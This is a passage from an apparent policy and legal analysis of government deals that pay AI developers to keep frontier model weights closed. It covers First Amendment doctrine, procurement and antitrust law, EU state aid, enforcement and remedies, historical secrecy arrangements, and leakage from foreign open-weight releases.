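The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. According to the news outlet SAN (2026), regulators loosened the rules before the rehearing finished, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that other courts have cited it widely.

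*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding in the Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but said that judges should consider what code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules restricting such posts were valid.

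A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court treated code as speech but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. Source code has a stronger claim to protection as speech than weights do, and even its protection is limited when the code does something harmful.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that weights are instructions for a machine, that people don't use them to communicate, and that even a skilled engineer can't read them. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's comparison to a new padlock, which isn't speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain it. He and two co-authors add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes the weights. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also classify sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher think the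 First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Paradis (2024) makes the main opposing argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He distinguishes the algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, from the weights, which are data drawn from a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose the texts in that collection and decide how much weight to give each, much as an editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, and Paradis sees no reason why encoding the compilation in a model should remove its protection. He adds that music is protected speech even though nobody can read it from a CD without a player.

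The CD comparison is weak, because a player reproduces an existing recording, while a model can produce sentences nobody wrote or intended. The editorial argument is stronger. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. A court could forbid the government to punish a developer's choice of training data and still allow a rule against publishing models that help people make biological weapons. Rozenshtein and his co-authors accept part of the editorial argument, since they expect courts to strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

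Whether a promise to keep weights closed is lawful depends partly on how strictly courts review it. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Rozenshtein and his co-authors think courts would apply intermediate scrutiny at most. That standard requires an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech, and a restriction that goes no further than necessary. A promise that covers only models with dangerous test results might survive either standard, but one that covers every large model would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny.

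Users may also have First Amendment rights. Rozenshtein concedes that a restriction on weights could violate those rights if it stopped people from using a model, but in 2024 he thought most users were content with closed services. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States, which weakens Rozenshtein's argument. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

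Recent lawsuits have not resolved the question. According to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), a judge said in 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the case settled. Lyons thinks many outputs deserve protection, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for a similar view. But protection for outputs would not necessarily extend to publishing the weights, since a closed service can give users the same outputs. SAN reports that a company that sued over the June directive made no First Amendment argument.

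SpaceXAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Its appeal to the Ninth Circuit could determine how strictly courts examine AI disclosure rules generally, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The ruling would matter for a closure agreement that also required a firm to publish safety reports, but it wouldn't decide whether weights are speech.

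### Whether the state may pay for silence

If weights aren't speech, the First Amendment doesn't prevent most closure agreements. If they are, the agreement has to satisfy the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. The firm's consent isn't enough to make the agreement constitutional, because the government could otherwise buy silence it has no power to order.

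In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred staff in federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion as a method of family planning. An organisation running such a project could still offer this counselling through a separate programme with its own money. The Court held that the government may choose to fund one activity and not another.

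In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), by contrast, the Court struck down a condition on funding to fight HIV, as applied to the American groups that sued. Congress had offered the money only to organisations that adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide which activities to fund, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line is often unclear, partly because the government can define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition.

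Suppose M trains a model for free on a Department of Energy supercomputer and promises not to publish the weights. This looks more like *Rust*, because the condition covers only what the government helped to make, and M can publish any model it trains on its own machines. The department would have a stronger legal position if it set an end date for the restriction and let M's researchers publish papers about their methods, which are much more clearly speech than the weights.

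Even this agreement would carry some risk. A few months after *Rust*, a federal trial court in Washington ruled for Stanford University in a dispute over a government contract for artificial heart research. The contract would have required Stanford's researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary results, and the court held that this condition violated the First Amendment. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and scientific findings are easier to recognise as speech than model weights are. But an agency that funds a project does not automatically gain control over what is published.

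Now suppose GSA gives extra points only to firms that promise never to publish any frontier model. The promise would have no end date and would cover models that M builds with its own money and never sells to the government. If weights are speech, this condition looks much more like the one in the 2013 case. GSA could reply that it asks only for silence, whereas the HIV groups had to state a belief they might not hold. That difference is real, but the Court was also concerned about control over what the groups said with their own money.

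GSA might also rely on the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic decision. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But that term covered how the Pentagon could use the product it was buying and did not stop Anthropic from publishing anything.

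Judge Lin's decision supports a similar distinction between an agency's own purchases and a firm's wider business. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as National Law Review explains, but struck down a directive that forbade defence suppliers to do any business with Anthropic, even outside government contracts. GSA's preference would be milder, since M would lose only points in a competition, but it would still use federal contracts to influence what M does in its wider business.

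The government can better defend rewarding a firm for not publishing if it could lawfully ban publication. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a funding condition can't be unconstitutional if the government could impose it directly. Strong evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons would therefore support both a ban and an agreement to keep the weights closed. Without such evidence, the government may not be able to defend the agreement by calling it voluntary.

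A programme that simply paid firms to keep weights closed would be harder to classify. Supporters could say that closure is the activity Congress chose to fund. Opponents could answer that this argument would let the government buy anyone's silence by creating a programme for it. A federal appeals court faced a related problem in *Overbey v. Baltimore* (2019). The city had agreed to pay a woman $63,000 to settle a police misconduct claim on the condition that she not talk about it, and it withheld half when she commented online. The court refused to enforce the ban because of the public's interest in such speech. A court might give much less weight to the public's interest in a dangerous model, but M could still use the case to resist repaying a benefit.

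### Competition rules for federal purchasing

A purchasing preference also has to satisfy the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, whether or not weights are speech. The act generally requires agencies to let all qualified suppliers compete. An agency may add a restrictive condition only if its needs require it or another law authorises it. If a requirement to keep weights closed excluded Reflection from a competition, the company could complain to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

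An agency could plausibly ask a supplier not to publish the model it is buying, because attackers could otherwise practise on an identical copy. It would struggle to explain why the supplier must also withhold a different model. Giving bidders extra points for not publishing is easier to defend than requiring it, since agencies have wide discretion over how they score bids, but the points still have to relate to the purchase. A contract vehicle reserved for firms that don't publish would be harder to justify. The act has a public-interest exception, but the head of the agency must notify Congress 30 days in advance and can use the exception for only one purchase at a time.

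The President has separate power to set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. President Biden relied on it in 2021 to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three federal appeals courts kept the requirement at least partly blocked because they doubted that the power extended to workers' general health. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement but vacated its ruling after the government dropped the policy. A rule about everything a contractor publishes would face similar doubts.

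An agency generally can't make an advance purchase commitment with money that Congress hasn't provided. Congress solved this problem for medical defences in 2004 with Project BioShield, which set aside about $5.6 billion so the government could commit to buying vaccines and drugs before developers had finished them. A similar law for AI could also expressly authorise the closure condition, which would answer the objection under the 1984 act but not the constitutional one.

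### Antitrust exposure

Antitrust law becomes a problem if firms promise each other, as well as the government, to keep their weights closed. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the firms' reasons. If Meta, Nvidia, Reflection and Thinking Machines agreed that none of them would publish a frontier model, customers could argue that the agreement removed a cheap alternative to closed services. The firms would reply that publishing free weights isn't ordinary output, and no court appears to have decided that point.

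Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that a group of competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Successful private plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If customers proved an agreement had cost them $200 million, the firms would owe $600 million, and each firm could be liable for the whole amount.

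The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that government encouragement doesn't give firms antitrust immunity, after oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to support prices. Firms can safely lobby together for a law that requires closure, but they take a much greater risk if they agree among themselves to keep weights closed while they wait for it.

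The government could reduce the antitrust risk by signing a separate agreement with each firm and keeping the firms out of each other's negotiations. But a firm may be willing to keep its weights closed only if its competitors do the same, and a clause releasing it from its promise if a rival published would make the separate agreements look like a joint one. The Justice Department can tell firms in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue.

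The Defense Production Act might allow firms to agree to keep model weights closed without new legislation. Under the Act, the President can approve voluntary agreements between companies to help with national defence, and firms that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for an agreement meant to get more medical supplies to hospitals during the pandemic. A closure agreement would keep a product off the market, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the two alike, so a specific exemption from Congress would be safer.

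### European state aid

The EU's founding treaty also generally forbids member states from giving selected companies a financial advantage that distorts competition and affects trade within the EU. Governments must notify the European Commission of most large aid and wait for its approval. If they don't, the company may have to repay the money with interest, even if it has kept all its promises.

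If France gave its developer Mistral a free training run worth €120 million in return for keeping its model weights closed, that would almost certainly be state aid. The exemption for small grants usually covers only up to €300,000 over three years. If France instead bought Mistral's service at a market price after an open competition, the purchase would normally not be aid. Centrally managed EU funding also falls outside the state aid rules, but national money added to it may count as aid.

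Whether the other benefits are state aid depends on who pays for them. Limiting victims' right to sue probably isn't state aid, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *PreussenElektra* (2001) that an advantage must come from state resources. A government indemnity puts public money at risk, so it can be aid. Police protection and general warnings about hackers are ordinary public functions, but free space in a secure data centre could count as aid. A faster safety review usually costs the state too little to count, unless the government also waives a fee or a fine.

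The European Commission can approve aid that helps develop an economic activity without distorting competition too much. A government might find it awkward to describe withholding a product that way. It would also have to show additionality, meaning that the aid would change what the developer does. This would be difficult if the developer had never published a frontier model's weights. Britain's Subsidy Control Act of 2022 contains a similar principle. European and British officials would therefore need evidence of additionality before paying, but no general American law requires it.

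## Contract terms, detection of breach and remedies

A lawful agreement can still fail if the firm finds a way around the wording or decides that publishing is worth the penalty. Since the government can't undo a release, it has to close the likely loopholes in advance and make sure the firm would lose more by publishing than it would gain.

### Who the promise binds

The promise should bind the firm's parent company, its subsidiaries and anyone who jointly owns a covered model. If Nvidia promised to keep its frontier weights closed but Mistral, one of the eight laboratories in Nvidia's coalition, did not, Mistral could publish the weights of a model the two had built together. The agreement could require Nvidia to get the same promise from its partners before training starts.

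If another company buys all of a firm's shares, the firm's promise to keep its weights closed normally continues, because the firm that signed it still exists. A buyer that takes only the weights and the computers has not made that promise, so the agreement should forbid the firm to sell covered weights unless the buyer signs too.

Bankruptcy is a harder problem because American law lets a bankrupt company drop many contracts it hasn't finished performing, and the other party usually gets only a claim for money alongside the other creditors. A failed start-up's weights may be its most valuable asset, and the highest bidder may want to publish them. The government could ask for a security interest in the weights, similar to a bank's mortgage on a house, which would give it a claim on them ahead of most creditors. The start-up's lenders would probably object or charge more.

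### Leaks, early exits and disputes

The parties need to know whether a firm has broken its promise if a thief publishes the weights. A reasonable rule is to stop future benefits whenever the weights become public, whatever the cause, but demand repayment only if the firm leaked them or neglected agreed security measures. If every theft were excused, a firm could leak its own model and blame a hacker, but punishing every theft would be unfair to firms with good security and give them a reason to hide a break-in. If a spy steals the weights and keeps them secret, the promise and the benefits should both continue, since the public still doesn't have the model.

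An early exit also invites disputes. Firm M, the hypothetical developer with a release gap of $400 million, might announce that a new Chinese model matches its own and upload its weights the same day. If M is wrong, the government would find out too late to stop the release. The agreement should require M to give notice, perhaps 30 days, while an independent laboratory runs the agreed tests. If the laboratory misses the deadline, M should be free to publish. Otherwise the government could extend M's promise without paying more by delaying the tests.

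Courts are too slow to decide whether two models are comparable, but they can handle disputes about money. Under an ordinary federal contract, the agency's own contracting officer decides a dispute first, and the firm can then appeal. M would probably prefer a panel on which each side chooses one member and the two sides jointly choose a third. The members might need security clearances, because the government's test of cyber capability is classified.

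### What the government can detect

A public upload is easy to detect, since the firm usually announces it. To prove that the uploaded file is the covered model, M could give an independent custodian a hash of the model's weights at the start of the agreement. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice no other file produces the same one. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so the custodian would also need access to the original weights to compare them with a suspected copy. The comparison would usually identify a lightly fine-tuned copy, because most of its parameters would still be close to their original values.

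An anonymous upload is harder to judge, because M could have leaked the model deliberately and reported a theft. M controls its access logs, and a manager who arranged the leak could alter them. Outsiders with legitimate access are also plausible suspects. When a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. M could give each outside recipient a slightly different copy, which would help investigators trace a leaked file. It could also send its logs to the custodian as its systems create them.

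The agreement can also make a staged theft less profitable. Much of what M gains from an open model comes from promoting it, supporting it and selling related products. If the agreement bars M from doing any of this with a leaked model until the term ends, an anonymous leak will earn M much less than an official release.

A partner with a copy of the weights could publish a modified version under its own name. The developer could try to detect this by comparing the published model's parameters with its own, but this works less well if the partner has retrained the model heavily or removed parts of it. The agreement could also make the partner liable for anything its licensees publish, which would give it a reason to choose them carefully.

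A distilled successor is the hardest breach to prove, because it may share no parameters with the original. Similar answers wouldn't prove distillation, since a model can also come to resemble another by training on outputs that users have posted online. A rival could also distil M's model without M's help. An auditor would need records of how M trained the successor, so the agreement should require M to keep such records for every model it publishes during the term.

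### The condition for deterrence

If M gives notice that it plans to publish, the government may have time to ask a court to stop it, although the First Amendment could stand in the way. Once M has published, a judge can only make it pay. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to change M's mind beforehand. M has a financial reason to keep its promise if:

**benefits still to come + repayment + damages > gain from publishing now**

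M's gain from breaching the contract is its release gap for the rest of the term. If M could hide its responsibility, a penalty deters it only by the amount it expects to pay. For example, if the chance of proving M responsible is 40%, a $100 million repayment deters it as much as a certain $40 million penalty.

Suppose the government promises M $500 million in equal monthly payments over a year. Halfway through, M has received $250 million and is due another $250 million. Better open models have appeared, so M's release gap has fallen from $400 million to $300 million. If M's only penalty for publishing is losing the remaining payments, it will gain $300 million and lose $250 million, so breaking its promise leaves it $50 million better off.

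If M also has to repay the $250 million it has received, it will lose $500 million by releasing the weights and should stay closed. Full repayment also keeps the penalty constant throughout the year, because each month the payments M has yet to receive fall by about $42 million and the amount it would have to repay rises by the same amount.

The government can use the rule on leaks to deter a staged theft. Suppose the government has a 40% chance of proving that M was responsible, and M would still gain the full $300 million. If the payments continued after an unproved theft, M would expect to lose 40% of $500 million, or $200 million, and would leak the model. If the payments stop whenever the weights become public, M loses $250 million for certain and expects to repay another $100 million. This expected loss of $350 million exceeds the gain, so M would not leak the model. But M would also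 lose the $250 million in payments if the theft were real, so it would ask for a higher price to accept that risk.

The gain from publishing can also rise during the term. If a rival halved its prices, M's income from closed access might collapse, and free release would become more attractive. The government should therefore set the penalty well above the release gap it expects.

Damages can provide some of that margin. The harm from publishing a model would be hard to measure, so the agreement could name a sum in advance. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. M would have a good argument against a very large sum if a comparable open model was likely to appear within months.

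### Clawbacks, deposits, bonds and exclusion

Under a clawback, M must repay benefits it has already received. With a deposit, M hands over money at the start and gets it back with interest if it keeps its promise. With a bond, a financial company called a surety promises to pay the government if M breaks its promise, and can then recover the money from M. The government could also exclude M from later programmes.

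The table compares these for a penalty of $100 million. It assumes that M could earn 10% a year on its cash, that the government pays 4% interest on deposits and that a surety charges 2%.

| Remedy | Yearly cost to M if it keeps its promise | If M goes bankrupt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback | Almost nothing | The government may recover little | M can't return some benefits |
| Deposit | $6 million | The government already has the money | Start-ups need the cash |
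| Bond | $2 million | The surety pays | Sureties may refuse or demand collateral |
| Exclusion | Nothing | No effect | M may not need later programmes |

Clawback works best for cash. M could pay for the computing time it had used at a price fixed in the agreement, but it couldn't return a faster permit or a warning about hackers. If M had sold the government a service at a fair price, making M repay the whole price would be hard to justify. Congress could provide that a breach cancels M's immunity from liability, even for earlier accidents. Victims could then sue if the law also extended their deadline for suing.

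A start-up may have little money left by the time it breaks its promise to keep its weights closed. If it received computing time worth $139 million and has $50 million in the bank, the threat of a full clawback won't deter it much, because it couldn't repay that amount. Requiring a large deposit doesn't solve the problem, since a firm that could spare $139 million would have had less need of the computing time. The government can get the same effect as a deposit by holding back part of the reward until the term ends.

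Federal agencies have long required bonds for large construction projects. Sureties can price those bonds because they have a record of many builders failing to finish their work. They have no comparable record of AI firms breaking closure promises, and might demand collateral for the full amount, which would make the bond as expensive as a deposit.

Exclusion from federal contracts is a weak threat against a firm the government depends on. Agencies need Nvidia's chips, for example, so Nvidia would doubt that they would stop buying because it had published a model's weights. The threat would work better on a start-up that hoped for more public computing time. Federal purchasing rules also allow agencies to exclude a contractor only to protect the government, not to punish it for a breach.

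### If the government breaks its side

M also takes a risk by keeping its weights closed, because it gives up users and sales in the months when its model is most valuable and can't recover them if the government stops paying. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so an official's promise about later years may depend on money Congress hasn't yet appropriated. Standard federal contracts also let an agency cancel for its own convenience, in which case it pays the firm for the work done but not for the profit the firm expected later.

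A new president might also dislike the programme. Both recent administrations have supported open weights, and a future one might see payments for closure as a subsidy to a few large companies. President Biden's order on AI data centres on federal land lasted only six months.

Congress could reduce these risks by giving the whole sum at the start to an independent trustee, who would pay M each month. M would know that the money existed, and the government wouldn't lose it all if M published early.

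Changes in the rules are harder to guard against. M might agree to keep its weights closed in return for a fast safety review, and Congress might then abolish or lengthen the review. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s, federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress ended that treatment in 1989. The Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts even though Congress was free to change the rules. Some of the banks then spent years in court arguing about how much the government owed them. M would be safer if its agreement named the rules it was relying on and the sum it would receive if they changed.

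M also has a powerful remedy, since it can publish the weights if the payments stop. This would give officials a strong reason to pay on time, but a budget dispute in Congress could then lead to the release of a dangerous model. The agreement could require M to wait 60 days after a missed payment before publishing, with interest owed to M for the delay.

### Promises without penalties

AI companies have made several promises to governments and the public that carried none of these remedies. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House to test their models before release and protect unreleased weights from theft. The commitments didn't forbid companies from deliberately publishing weights, and Meta continued to release its Llama models. Several commitments were also so general that it would have been hard to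 tell when a company had broken them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy contained a firmer promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic changed the policy openly rather than secretly breaking it. M would still face the same pressure, because waiting puts a firm at a greater disadvantage when its competitors don't wait. Anthropic could change its policy alone, but a firm bound by a contract would need the other party's consent or have to pay for the breach.

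The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is more specific than the 2023 commitments, but its enforcement is no stronger. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to their controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required". It adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

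The follow-up meeting on 3 December set dates, which make failures easier to notice. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams by the end of 2026 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The committee may be independent of management, but it is still part of the company it reviews. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, included no penalty for missing either date.

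The Federal Trade Commission could give such promises some legal force. A company that breaks a public promise to its customers may be deceiving them, and Baker Botts reports that the agency is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. However, a company could reduce the risk of enforcement by announcing a change of policy first, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

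Even without penalties, the accord could make it easier to monitor a firm's promise to keep its weights closed. Meta and Nvidia, two of the firms most likely to publish a frontier model, have agreed to let outside auditors assess their controls. The same auditors could check access logs and training records for compliance with a closure agreement, if the firms let them report to the government.

### Compensation for secret inventions

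The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is an older American arrangement that combines secrecy with compensation. The Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime each order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, calculates that an average of 6,115 orders were in effect each year over a recent five-year period. Only about 15 new orders a year applied to private inventors. Most orders cover inventions by government employees or contractors.

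The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* lets an inventor claim compensation for the damage from a secrecy order and for any government use of the invention, once the Patent Office says the application would otherwise be ready for approval. The agency that asked for the order can settle the claim in full. If the agency and the inventor can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. If M relied on a similar rule and officials valued its loss at $400 million, they could pay it at most $300 million without a full settlement.

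Compensation can take many years. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the inventor had applied for a patent in 1945. The Patent Office told him in 1951 that it could have allowed 14 of his patent claims without the secrecy order. The military departments refused to compensate him, and he sued in 1956. A federal appeals court let his case continue and said the trial could be closed to the public. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks secrecy orders, lists a claim that two inventors brought against the Air Force in 2014. Nestor reports that a House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

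The act differs from a closure promise because the inventor has no choice and learns the payment only afterwards. The inventor may not learn why the invention is sensitive, since the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. M would be unlikely to accept such terms voluntarily. Before signing, it would want to know the payment, the length of the term and the grounds for ending it.

The act contains a penalty much like the loss of future benefits. An inventor who discloses the invention despite an order can lose the patent and, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, all claims against the government based on the invention. Wilful disclosure is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. These penalties come too late if the inventor published before applying, which Nestor says patent law allows in some circumstances. An AI firm doesn't need a patent to publish weights,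 so the government would have to reach an agreement with it before release.

### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

Researchers made a voluntary arrangement with the NSA in the early 1980s, after several disputes about secrecy. One of them began when the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or tell Davida how to appeal. The office withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

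In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, created a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it couldn't assess the need for secrecy without access to classified information. It recommended that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The NSA would ask for changes or delays, with explanations where possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of two people chosen by the NSA and three chosen by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

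By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the voluntary review system. It found security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the solution. But the field published up to about 100 papers a year, so the agency may have missed many. The NSA worried that a paper with a radical breakthrough could slip through, especially since journals were considering papers while it reviewed them. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article that called for legislation, concluded that the voluntary system had failed. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, opposed any restraints and feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

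Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA understood the subject well. Frontier AI also has few developers, and government testers already examine some of their models. But a professor could usually change a sentence or delay a paper without losing much money, while M would give up $400 million. The arrangement also included no reward for cooperating and no penalty for ignoring the NSA's advice.

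In December 1980 the National Science Foundation awarded a cryptography research grant on condition that it could review potentially classified results before publication. The researcher did not have to wait for a review that took longer than 60 days. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording for its researcher Ronald Rivest and negotiated a different version before he received his grant in 1981. A wider study in 1982 recommended limits on contract clauses that control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

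Voluntary cooperation over cryptography returned in 2026, this time with AI companies. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a method designed to resist quantum computers. It had first shown drafts to independent cryptographers and the government, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that federal agencies then said more than one AI company had told them about discoveries affecting encryption systems in use.

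The NSA may have asked for more than early notice. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, relays press reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December. If the companies agreed, that would be weak evidence that M would stay closed without payment, because pausing one line of research probably costs a large laboratory much less than withholding a finished product.

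## Whether domestic bargains work while foreign firms can release

A domestic contract to keep weights closed can bind Meta or Nvidia, but not foreign firms such as Moonshot or DeepSeek that never agreed to it. Its value therefore depends on when foreign firms release their own weights.

### The weakest link

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer illustrated it with a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so raising the others doesn't prevent flooding. Open weights have the same structure because the public gets a capability as soon as any developer releases it.

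A bargain that stops a firm from releasing a model's weights delays public access to comparable weights only until someone else releases them. If someone else does so before the firm would have, the bargain causes no delay. The delay also can't last longer than the firm's promise to keep the weights closed.

Suppose the government pays Firm M, the hypothetical developer with a release gap of $400 million, $500 million to keep its weights closed for 12 months. The table counts months from the day the best closed model first reaches a capability. In the cases where foreign developers release weights, they trail that model by four months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for open models.

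| Case | M would publish | Foreign release | Delay | Cost per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M is level with the closed frontier | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months | $125 million |
| M also trails by four months | Month 4 | Month 4 | None | The whole $500 million buys nothing |
| Foreign developers stop releasing | Month 0 or 4 | None | 12 months | $42 million |

Leakage is the loss of a restriction's effect when developers it doesn't cover release comparable models. In the first case, M stays closed for 12 months but this delays the public's access by only four months, so two-thirds of the promised delay is lost. In the second case all of the delay is lost, and in the third case none of it is.

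The second case is closest to the situation in late 2026, because Muse Spark Open and Beam are no stronger overall than the best Chinese open models.

The third case assumes that no other American firm publishes a comparable model. If Reflection released one six months after M would have released its own, M's promise would delay the release of a model at that level by six months instead of 12. To get the full 12 months, the government would have to sign up every domestic firm that could reach the same level during the term, which would raise the cost.

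### Measuring the delay for each capability

Kimi K3 was further behind the closed models in hacking than on general benchmarks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government testers measured its hacking ability in July 2026. In one test, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while K3 never did.

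K3 did better on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from them.

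If M had been about to publish a model as good at hacking as those closed ones, its promise would have kept from the public a skill that K3 did not supply, possibly for longer than four months. A government should therefore estimate, separately for each dangerous capability, when a foreign firm will release a model that has it.

### Paying for an uncertain delay

The government won't know foreign release dates when it signs. Suppose there is a 25% chance that foreign developers stop releasing for the year, and otherwise they release four months behind the closed frontier. If M is level with that frontier, the expected delay is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 months. If M trails by four months, it is 0.25 × 12 = 3 months, and the promise only protects against a dangerous American release in a year when nobody else would have published.

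An early exit makes that insurance much cheaper. If the government pays monthly and the promise ends as soon as a comparable open model appears, a firm that trails by four months receives the full $500 million only if foreign developers stop, so the expected cost falls to $125 million. M should accept this more readily than a fixed term because it can publish on the same day as its foreign competitor.

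The early exit works less well if M's models are level with the frontier. M would give up its four most valuable months and then lose the payments when a Chinese model arrived, so it would want more money early in the term.

### Foreign developers that build on American weights

So far the calculation assumes that foreign developers would release on the same dates whatever M does. But if M publishes its weights, they can study the model's design, train it further or train their own models on its answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek published two models it had made by further training Meta's Llama.

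Suppose Chinese developers would reach the next generation of capability in month 12 on their own, or in month 10 with help from M's weights. By staying closed, M would delay the public's access to the current generation by four months and to the next by two. The extra benefit is largest when M is ahead, because a Chinese laboratory learns much less from a model that is no better than its own.

Closing the weights removes only one source of help for foreign developers, who can still distil a closed model by buying access to it and can read the papers that M's researchers publish. A promise that also stopped the papers would slow foreign developers more, but it would harm science more and be much harder to defend in an American court.

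### Bargains with firms and agreements with states

A domestic programme might need to sign agreements with only the four American firms most likely to publish a frontier model. An agreement with China would need only one Chinese signature, but Beijing would then have to control Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other firms. An international agreement could involve only a few states for now, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to an estimate cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

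If a US firm breaks its promise to keep its weights closed, the government can sue it. If a Chinese firm released weights in breach of a treaty, no court could make China pay unless China had agreed to that court's authority. Washington could retaliate by letting its own firms publish their weights, but that would put more dangerous models into circulation and wouldn't withdraw the Chinese one.

Anyone can see when a developer has published weights, so this part of an agreement would be easier to verify than a limit on secret missile tests. Disputes would arise over whether a model was capable enough to be covered, or whether a state had arranged an apparent leak. An American auditor can inspect M's training records and access logs, but Beijing is unlikely to let American officials do the same at Alibaba, and Washington would probably refuse Chinese inspectors at Meta.

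Governments also negotiate slowly compared with AI development. An agency with the necessary authority might sign a contract with M within months, and a treaty can take years, but a Chinese model might match M's in four months. A state that acts alone on its own companies can move faster than a contract or treaty allows, as China showed in October 2026.

### The US-China talks after September

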